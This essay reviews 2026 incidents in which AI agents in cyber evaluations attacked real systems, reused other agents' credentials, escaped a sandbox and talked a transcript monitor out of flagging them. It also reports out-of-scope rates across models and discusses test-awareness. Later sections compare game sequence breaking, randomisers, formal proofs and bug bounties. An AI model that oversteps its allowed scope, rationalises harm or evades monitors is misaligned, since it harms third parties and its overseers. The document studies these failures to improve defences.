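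Explicit instructions about the internet had also seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and several off-limits systems, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet connection.

In a number of runs, another mistake, this one in the prompt, led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. The institute thinks this probably encouraged agents to go out of scope, but it doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also did so in runs where they had the information they needed.

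The runs weren't fully separate, either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential left by another company's agent. A designer who tests each run alone would miss this kind of cooperation. The overlap also means the ten runs aren't independent evidence of how often agents misbehave.

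The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. The institute is now adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Staff must also justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

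### Internet access by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests whose designers thought they had blocked internet access. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, had supplied simulated networks for CTF challenges. The prompts told agents that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

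In four runs of one challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and broke into the systems of a real company with the same name. In another challenge, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An internal research model couldn't reach its target and broke into an unrelated company's application instead, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic says the agents used basic techniques against the affected organisations, so these cases are better evidence of persistence than of technical skill.

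Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six with unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent will misuse an open connection when it gets stuck. In three of the four incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after failing to reach its target, and the total doesn't show how many other runs had both an open connection and a stuck agent. The first review also missed the fourth incident. A second search, over about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work, found no other cases as serious.

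OpenAI's models had a similar problem in Irregular's tests. A fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and a model that had been told it was offline attacked the site. OpenAI attributes this to the open internet connection and a basic weakness in the site, not to a sophisticated escape. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of runs in its post, so we can't compare its rate of such incidents with Anthropic's.

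Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since strengthened its monitoring and test environments, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular paused the evaluations involving OpenAI's models and added safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, scope and monitoring.

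### A boundary that agents defeated

OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of incident on 21 July 2026. Its models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then gained access to Hugging Face's systems. In this case the designers had built a barrier, but they wrongly assumed the agents couldn't get through it.

Early coverage made the cases sound more alike than they were. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that Anthropic's Claude models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic says the models used a path that was already open.

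The difference affects what designers should do. Someone could have checked from inside Irregular's environment, before the first run, whether it could reach the internet. That check wouldn't have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's barrier, which would have seemed to work until someone found the way through. In the earlier search model, even a weak searcher has a high chance of getting through an open connection on each attempt. Ordinary testers may have almost no chance of getting through an unknown vulnerability, even if a stronger searcher has a good one.

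A stronger barrier would not have solved the UK institute's problem either, unless it also restricted the access the institute had chosen to provide. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes more broadly that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is the security-mindset advice not to rely on an assumption that the design can remove.

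### What the agents took to be real

Anthropic first said that its models had been misled in the Irregular incidents, and that they treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline. After a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were too willing to risk harm to finish the task.

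Investigators tested this by restarting runs from chosen points with altered evidence. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 shown individual results from the run, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system.

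Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When restarted with the original evidence, it took some action involving the company's systems in 69% of samples. With extra evidence that the company was real, the rate was 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

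Clear rules therefore helped with Opus 4.7, and Anthropic thinks that clearly stating the scope would probably have prevented the original incidents. The UK test is a reason to doubt this, because its prompt did state a scope. In a later simulation based on the incidents, Anthropic gave models CTF tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated limits, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Written rules are worth having, but they don't stop an agent that ignores them or argues its way around them.

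The same arguments can mislead a guard. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads agents' transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the model's reasoning was removed from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half. It had accepted the model's mistaken claim that the environment was simulated. This is an example of guards that share a flaw, and Anthropic says it is working on the problem. Its newer live monitors, designed to detect and block sandbox escapes, caught the behaviour reliably.

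*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK test and found similar reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The pattern was strongest in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

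Several of the agents in these incidents kept searching because they had no intended way to finish or couldn't find one. The comparison with speedrunners is closest in these cases, although at least one of the agents tried repeatedly to stop.

### Newer models and suspicion of tests

Anthropic built two simulated tests to compare its models. One was the CTF task with no solution inside its stated limits. The other gave agents ordinary programming and data work that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

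| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF test | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models did much better in the sandbox test. Anthropic singles out Mythos 5 as the worst in its text, but its chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6. Progress in the CTF test is less clear, since Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A model that almost never tries to leave a sandbox may therefore still act harmfully when a task seems to call for an attack.

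An automated auditor steered each scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the CTF rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic doesn't know how often models meet conditions like those in the tests during ordinary use.

Training probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic had created practice tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded a model only for accepting that it couldn't finish. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, while an experimental version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

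Flaws in training tasks may do the opposite. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit faulty tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. A model that learns to finish tasks by any available shortcut can apparently keep doing so even when that means crossing a security boundary.

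Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule out this effect on its results, because a model that concludes it is in one of these simulations is correct.

A low rate in a test could therefore be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model crosses the boundary in 1% of scenarios when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 89% of scenarios, its overall rate is 0.89 × 1% + 0.11 × 20%, or about 3.1%. In real use, without the suspicion, the rate would be 20%.

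Suspecting a test could also make a model more likely to cross the boundary. In every run of Anthropic's CTF simulation that included a severely harmful action, the model reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. If a model crosses the boundary in 3.5% of the scenarios it suspects are tests and in none of the others, its overall rate is again about 3.1%, but its rate in real use would be zero. The two models therefore can't be distinguished by their overall rates.

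Experts disagree about the improvement since Mythos 5 for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. Both explanations could be true. Comparing how often models misbehave with and without stating a suspicion would help, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the others in other ways.

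Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The Irregular incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 was attacking real systems when it wrote that it was in a simulation.

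## What happened when designers changed their methods

The organisations involved in the 2026 AI incidents have since restricted internet access and improved their monitoring, but it is too early to tell how well this works. Game developers, software engineers and console makers changed their methods longer ago, and some records show what followed. A period without new reported flaws is little evidence that a change worked unless people kept searching. Other things may also have changed at the same time. For example, Nintendo's programmers made fewer simple input mistakes by 1996, but they also had better tools and more experience.

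### Blocking known routes in *Metroid Prime*

In *Metroid Prime*, the player controls Samus, a bounty hunter who reaches new areas by collecting equipment. Beating the rock monster Thardus gives her the Spider Ball, which lets her climb magnetic tracks. One of these tracks leads towards the Ice Beam, so the designers expected players to beat Thardus first.

Players found two ways up the track without the Spider Ball, according to *Ice Beam Before Thardus*, a page on the fan site Metroid2002. They could press Samus against the left side of the track until she stuck to it and slid upwards, or turn her into a ball and throw her up the wall with carefully timed bombs. In a later room, she could jump from a small post sticking out of a wall light to a ledge. Once players had the Ice Beam, they could also get the Gravity Suit early. Metroid2002's *Without Grapple Geothermal Core* explains how they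 could skip Thardus completely with a further trick to get the Plasma Beam.

The Cutting Room Floor's *Metroid Prime/Version Differences* lists what the developers changed in later releases. They built the first version on 29 October 2002. The second, built a week later, added an invisible wall to prevent a sequence break in a different area from the Thardus skip. Steven Banks didn't demonstrate that skip until January 2003, so the developers had found at least one unplanned route before then. Most of the other repairs came in the European, Japanese and third North American versions, built in February and March 2003.

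| Repair | Version | What players did next |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the way to the Plasma Beam and the Grapple Beam with a mineral that only a Power Bomb destroys | European | Collected a Power Bomb early and destroyed the mineral |
| Removing a stalagmite that players had used as a foothold | Japanese | Jumped off a creature called a Puddle Spore |
| Preventing players from dashing while they scan an object | All three | Dashed off a plant in a nearby room |
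| Locking the Plasma Beam's door until the player has the Grapple Beam | Third North American | A 2013 guide reports no way to get the Plasma Beam early |

The first three repairs left a similar route open, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. The mineral failed because it required an item that players could also collect out of order. Metroid2002's *PAL Differences* recommends fetching a Power Bomb expansion available any time after the Ice Beam. The lock was stronger because it checked directly for the item players were supposed to have.

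FT-Sprite's *Metroid Prime Speedrun/Sequence Break Guide* (2013) covers the third North American version. FT-Sprite could still climb the track to the Ice Beam, although only from a very precise position, and collected several other items early, but had to beat Thardus to finish the game. FT-Sprite also called getting the Space Jump Boots first nearly impossible in this version. More than three years later, another player reported doing it within two or three tries, using the method from the European version.

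The remaining barriers may have held mainly because few people tested them. Metroid2002's *Version Differences* says speedrunners preferred the first version, in which every known trick works. FT-Sprite expected serious runners to ignore the third North American version, noting that a major speedrunning site had no category for it.

Players kept searching the first version and finding routes. In 2009 they discovered a glitch that could in theory skip part of the final boss fight, but it was random and left them almost unable to see where they were going. Kotaku Australia reports that, nine years later, a runner called Vertigo found a reliable method that uses an enemy's attack to push Samus out of bounds. It saves nearly a minute in an ordinary speedrun and nearly ten minutes in one that collects as few items as possible.

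Fixes can also be lost. In the first version of *Metroid Prime*, if a player left a certain room without picking up an artifact, it was gone when they returned, and they could not finish the game. Later versions fixed this, but the bug returned in the 2023 remaster, according to GoNintendo's *Metroid Prime Remastered reintroduces a game-breaking bug from the original release*. A designer who starts from an older version has to check every earlier fix again.

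It isn't clear why the developers made all these changes. In the *Interview with LeRoy Strauss*, a fan site asked Strauss about the development team's attitude to sequence breaking, and he was flattered that people had studied the game so closely. He wasn't sure whether Nintendo or the studio, Retro, had requested the repairs, and guessed that it was a bit of both.

Nintendo was more open about a November 2021 patch for *Metroid Dread*, which removed a glitch that made Samus invincible. Automaton's *Metroid Dread invincibility glitch patched* (2021) reports Nintendo's explanation that the glitch "may occur unintentionally". A reader commenting on Nintendo Life's *Metroid Dread Version 1.0.3 Is Now Available* (2021) was glad that other glitches and sequence breaks remained. The patch seems meant to protect ordinary players from accidents, so the remaining glitches and sequence breaks don't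 show that it failed.

### Making a route harmless

*Metroid Prime*'s developers fixed the missing artifact bug in two ways. In the European and Japanese versions, the artifact stays in the room if the player leaves without it. In the third North American version, the doors stay locked until the player picks it up.

The locked doors work only if the player has no other way out of the room, because the artifact might still disappear if someone passes through a wall. Keeping the artifact in place works however the player gets out, so the designers don't have to think of every exit. They only need to recognise that leaving without it would be a problem. The crates outside the map boundaries of *Deus Ex* work in the same way.

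*Metroid: Zero Mission* (2004), a remake of the first *Metroid*, went further and included caverns that let players bypass sections of the game. Wikitroid's *Sequence Breaking* also describes wall jumps and repeated bomb jumps that get players into rooms earlier than intended. Without accounts from the designers, it is hard to tell which early routes they planned and which they overlooked. Asked whether *Metroid Prime 2* would allow sequence breaking, Strauss replied that it was up to Nintendo and the design team to make it available "as secrets... or accidents".

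Other developers have acknowledged determined players directly. In *Super Paper Mario*, players who get over a flagpole are accused of being sequence breakers. Cook and colleagues observe that more games now have built-in timers and other features for speedrunners. A patch for *Prince of Persia: The Lost Crown* removed the easy versions of one powerful glitch, but players then found another powerful trick. A later update added a speedrun mode with a timer.

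*Metroid Fusion* (2002) combines both approaches. Its designers hid a conversation for players who use a difficult series of moves to reach a certain place early. They also locked a door there so that those players couldn't skip an important upgrade. The designers anticipated that route, but players later found a very different one. They could use bombs outside the normal map to corrupt the saved game so that it listed a boss as already dead. Kotaku Australia reports that the speedrun record fell from nearly 73 minutes to under 51 within days of the discovery.

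Making a route harmless is therefore a good option when the designer can control its consequences. A game can let players collect an item early and still work. A CTF organiser can protect the server from a contestant who finds an unintended solution, but can't take back the flag once the contestant has seen it.

### Checking that no key is behind its own lock

A game randomiser is a program that shuffles a game's items so that people can replay it without knowing where everything is. It must keep the game possible to finish. In *Evaluation of Algorithms for Randomizing Key Item Locations in Game Worlds*, Johnson, Trahan and colleagues give the example of a hammer that breaks rocks. If the randomiser hides the hammer under a rock, the player can never get it.

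To prevent this, the randomiser represents the game as a graph, which is a set of places joined by paths. Each path has a rule for which items the player needs to take that path. The randomiser starts with the places a player can reach without any items, adds the items found there to the player's inventory, checks which paths have opened, and repeats.

Suppose a small game has a hammer, a boat and a map. One chest is in the open, one is behind a rock, and one is across a river. Some players also know a difficult jump that gets them across the river without the boat. There are six ways to arrange the items:

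| Open chest | Behind the rock | Across the river | Can an ordinary player get everything? | Can a player who knows the jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Boat | Map | Yes | Yes |
| Hammer | Map | Boat | No | Yes |
| Boat | Map | Hammer | Yes | Yes |
| Boat | Hammer | Map | No | No |
| Map | Boat | Hammer | No | Yes |
| Map | Hammer | Boat | No | No |

Only two of the six arrangements work for everyone. A randomiser could generate random arrangements until one passes the check, but in a large game this might take thousands of attempts. Johnson and colleagues describe a better method called Assumed Fill. It starts as if the player has every item, then removes one, finds the places the player can still reach without it, and puts the item in one of them. Repeating this for each item ensures that none ends up behind its own lock.

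One-way paths make it harder to check whether a player can finish a given arrangement. In *Randomizers in Video Games*, Berger (2024) proves that this check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In the proof, one-way paths force the player to choose between items. Johnson and colleagues' check is fast, but it restarts from the beginning of the game after each new item, so it assumes that the player can always go back. Berger avoids the difficult check by building each arrangement step by step, using only places from which the player can return. This took less than a second on a laptop for the 100 items in *Metroid Prime*.

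People who know the game write the rules. Randovania, a randomiser for several *Metroid* games, has a database of the items and tricks that a player needs to cross each part of a room. Even firing a Super Missile in *Metroid Prime* requires three pieces of equipment, at least five missiles and a suitable visor. The database sorts tricks by difficulty, from "Beginner" to "Expert", with an extra "Hypermode" level for tricks that are unfair or might damage a saved game.

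Players then choose which tricks the randomiser may require. Archipelago's *Game Options* has "Glitchless", "Glitched" and "No Logic" settings. The VARIA Randomizer for *Super Metroid* is meant to produce a game that players can finish "using the known techniques of the chosen preset".

This guarantee fails if the rules include something the player can't do. This could happen with the repaired versions of *Metroid Prime*, where an arrangement might require a trick that no longer worked. Randovania's *Metroid Prime* explains that the randomiser detects which version the player has and undoes that version's fixes for bugs and sequence breaks.

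Rules can also omit a restriction. The boss Trinexx in *A Link to the Past* requires both a fire rod and an ice rod. A randomiser for the game could make either rod the reward for beating Trinexx, which made about one game in 154 impossible to finish.

Missing glitches matter much less to a randomiser than to a designer who wants to guarantee that there is no other route. If a player knows a trick that isn't in the rules, the randomiser's planned route to the end still exists, but the designer's guarantee can be false. In the boat example, the original rules correctly show that two arrangements work. They also seem to rule out the other four, but the jump makes two of those possible.

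Extra tricks can still trap a player, for example by getting Samus into a pit she can't escape. Players call these traps softlocks. In *Softlock Detection for Super Metroid with Computation Tree Logic*, Mawhorter and Smith (2021) developed an automatic check for them, using a logic that can express whether some way forward always remains. The check works on a simplified, tile-based version of the game, so its results depend on how accurately that version represents Samus's movement.

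A similar assumption caused trouble in a mathematical proof about Nintendo games. In *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard*, Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues (2012) designed pieces of levels that could represent a difficult logic problem, so that the player could reach the end only if the problem had a solution. The proof assumed that the games followed the developers' intended rules, without major glitches.

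In *CS researchers claim SMB1 levels are PSPACE-hard*, a tool-assisted player told Personman that one piece relied on Samus being unable to enter a narrow tunnel from the side while jumping or falling, which she can do in *Super Metroid*. The player thought the result was still correct because a different piece could do the same job. A later paper about *Super Mario Bros.* used levels designed to withstand glitches too, but only known ones.

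### What a machine-checked proof covers

To verify a program formally, engineers first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, and software called a proof checker verifies every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make this method common. An AI system may write nonsense, but the checker will reject it. The checker is small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

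Testing checks inputs one at a time, but a proof can cover all of them, even when a program has as many possible inputs as the one in MIRI's example. A proof could have ruled out the out-of-bounds write in *The Lost Levels*, even if nobody had realised that players could use it to reach the ending.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system). Its proof shows that the code meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code.

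The proof still assumes that the specification describes what people want and that the hardware behaves as described. It doesn't cover timing side channels like those in the STAC contests.

Other proved systems have failed in the parts that their proofs didn't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions, mostly where the proved code met unproved code. The proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered, and the researchers knew where else to look.

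AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

These proofs have specific limits. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread (doing one thing at a time) and the input is no longer than a set size. It doesn't cover other kinds of error. The seL4 proof covers much more of what its program does, so the number of libraries alone is a poor measure of progress.

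Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that making proofs easier to produce could free engineers from racing to patch each new vulnerability. Galois is a verification company, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument is strongest for well-defined properties such as memory safety. It is harder to apply to a goal like "the agent harms nobody", which someone would first have to state precisely.

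### Inviting outsiders to search

Designers can also ask other people to find routes they missed. Cook and colleagues report that developers often invite speedrunners to test games. Strauss joked that the people who broke *Metroid Prime* should become testers for Nintendo.

Speedrunners are useful as testers partly because they look for different things. Cook and colleagues explain that ordinary testers concentrate on errors that spoil the game, while a glitch that helps a speedrunner may not bother anyone else. A good study of whether speedrunners improve testing would compare similar games tested with and without them, but I know of no such study.

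There are better numbers for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied three years of bounties for two web browsers:

| Browser | Total cost | Bounties paid | Average payment | Share of the flaws fixed in security advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | about $580,000 | 501 | about $1,160 | 28% |
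| Firefox | about $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 | 24% |

Both programmes were good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers. Outsiders kept searching because the companies kept paying them, and found about a quarter of the flaws. These figures count only flaws that were found and fixed, so they can't show how many remained.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years after their initial discovery. In a typical year, outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. Different groups of searchers evidently find different flaws, so a designer can't assume that one group has found most of them. The collection may not be typical, though, because its owners had chosen flaws they could exploit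 and had kept them secret.

### Leaving less to attack

Designers can also remove functions that a searcher might use, which closes every route through them, including routes nobody has imagined. CAISI did this when it took its programming tests offline.

Removing functions can also make the rest of a system easier to check. In *Super Mario Bros.*, almost everything resets once it is far enough off the screen. Aloupis and colleagues show that, because the game stores so little, the number of possible situations stays manageable even in a long level, and a program could check them all. This result again assumes that the game follows its intended rules.

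Attackers had little to work with when they tried to hack Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013. Its designers had closed off the method used to hack the previous console, the Xbox 360, and outsiders could see very little of what the processor was doing. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) reports that it took more than 12 years for someone to hack the console properly.

In 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM, the start-up code built into the console's chip. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. According to the outline in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), two precisely timed drops in voltage made the processor skip a memory protection and then run data that Gaasedelen controlled.

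The attack made the processor execute the code incorrectly, so it didn't need a mistake in the code. Even a perfect proof about the boot program would not have ruled out the attack if the proof assumed working hardware. Microsoft could remove many functions from the console, but it would still need electricity, and the owner controls the power supply.

The owner can also retry without limit. Such a search takes between roughly 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Guess limits work in puzzle hunts because the organisers control the answer checker, but Microsoft couldn't stop someone from restarting their own console.

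Twelve years is an impressive record for a product that millions of people had at home, but the design wasn't the only reason for it. Microsoft also let owners run their own software in a developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console. It is unclear how many skilled people kept trying.

### The practices compared

The table also includes writing down every guard, as in STAC, and limiting guesses, as in puzzle hunts.

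| Practice | Evidence that it helped | How it failed or could fail | Does it depend on imagining the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known routes | Later versions of *Metroid Prime* allowed fewer sequence breaks, but few speedrunners tested them | Players used other footholds or got the required item early; a remaster brought back an old bug | Yes |
| Making routes harmless | The artifact in *Metroid Prime* stays available however the player leaves | Some consequences can't be undone, such as revealing a flag | No, but the designer must foresee the harm |
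| Checking by rule | Randomisers quickly produce games that players can finish | Wrong or missing rules | Not to show that a route exists; yes to show that there are no others |
| Machine-checked proof | Researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols of three systems | Bugs in unproved parts; false assumptions about hardware | Not within the proof's assumptions |
| Inviting outsiders | Bounties led to about a quarter of the fixes in two browsers | Many flaws survive for years | No, but someone must find the route |
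| Removing functions | The Xbox One's hardware defences held for over 12 years | An attack through the power supply, which the console needs | Not for routes through the removed functions |
| Writing down every guard | STAC's designers noticed several missing guards | A listed guard can still contain a mistake | Partly |
| Limiting attempts | Guess limits stopped puzzle-hunt teams from trying every answer | A searcher may need only a few attempts, or may practise on a copy | No |
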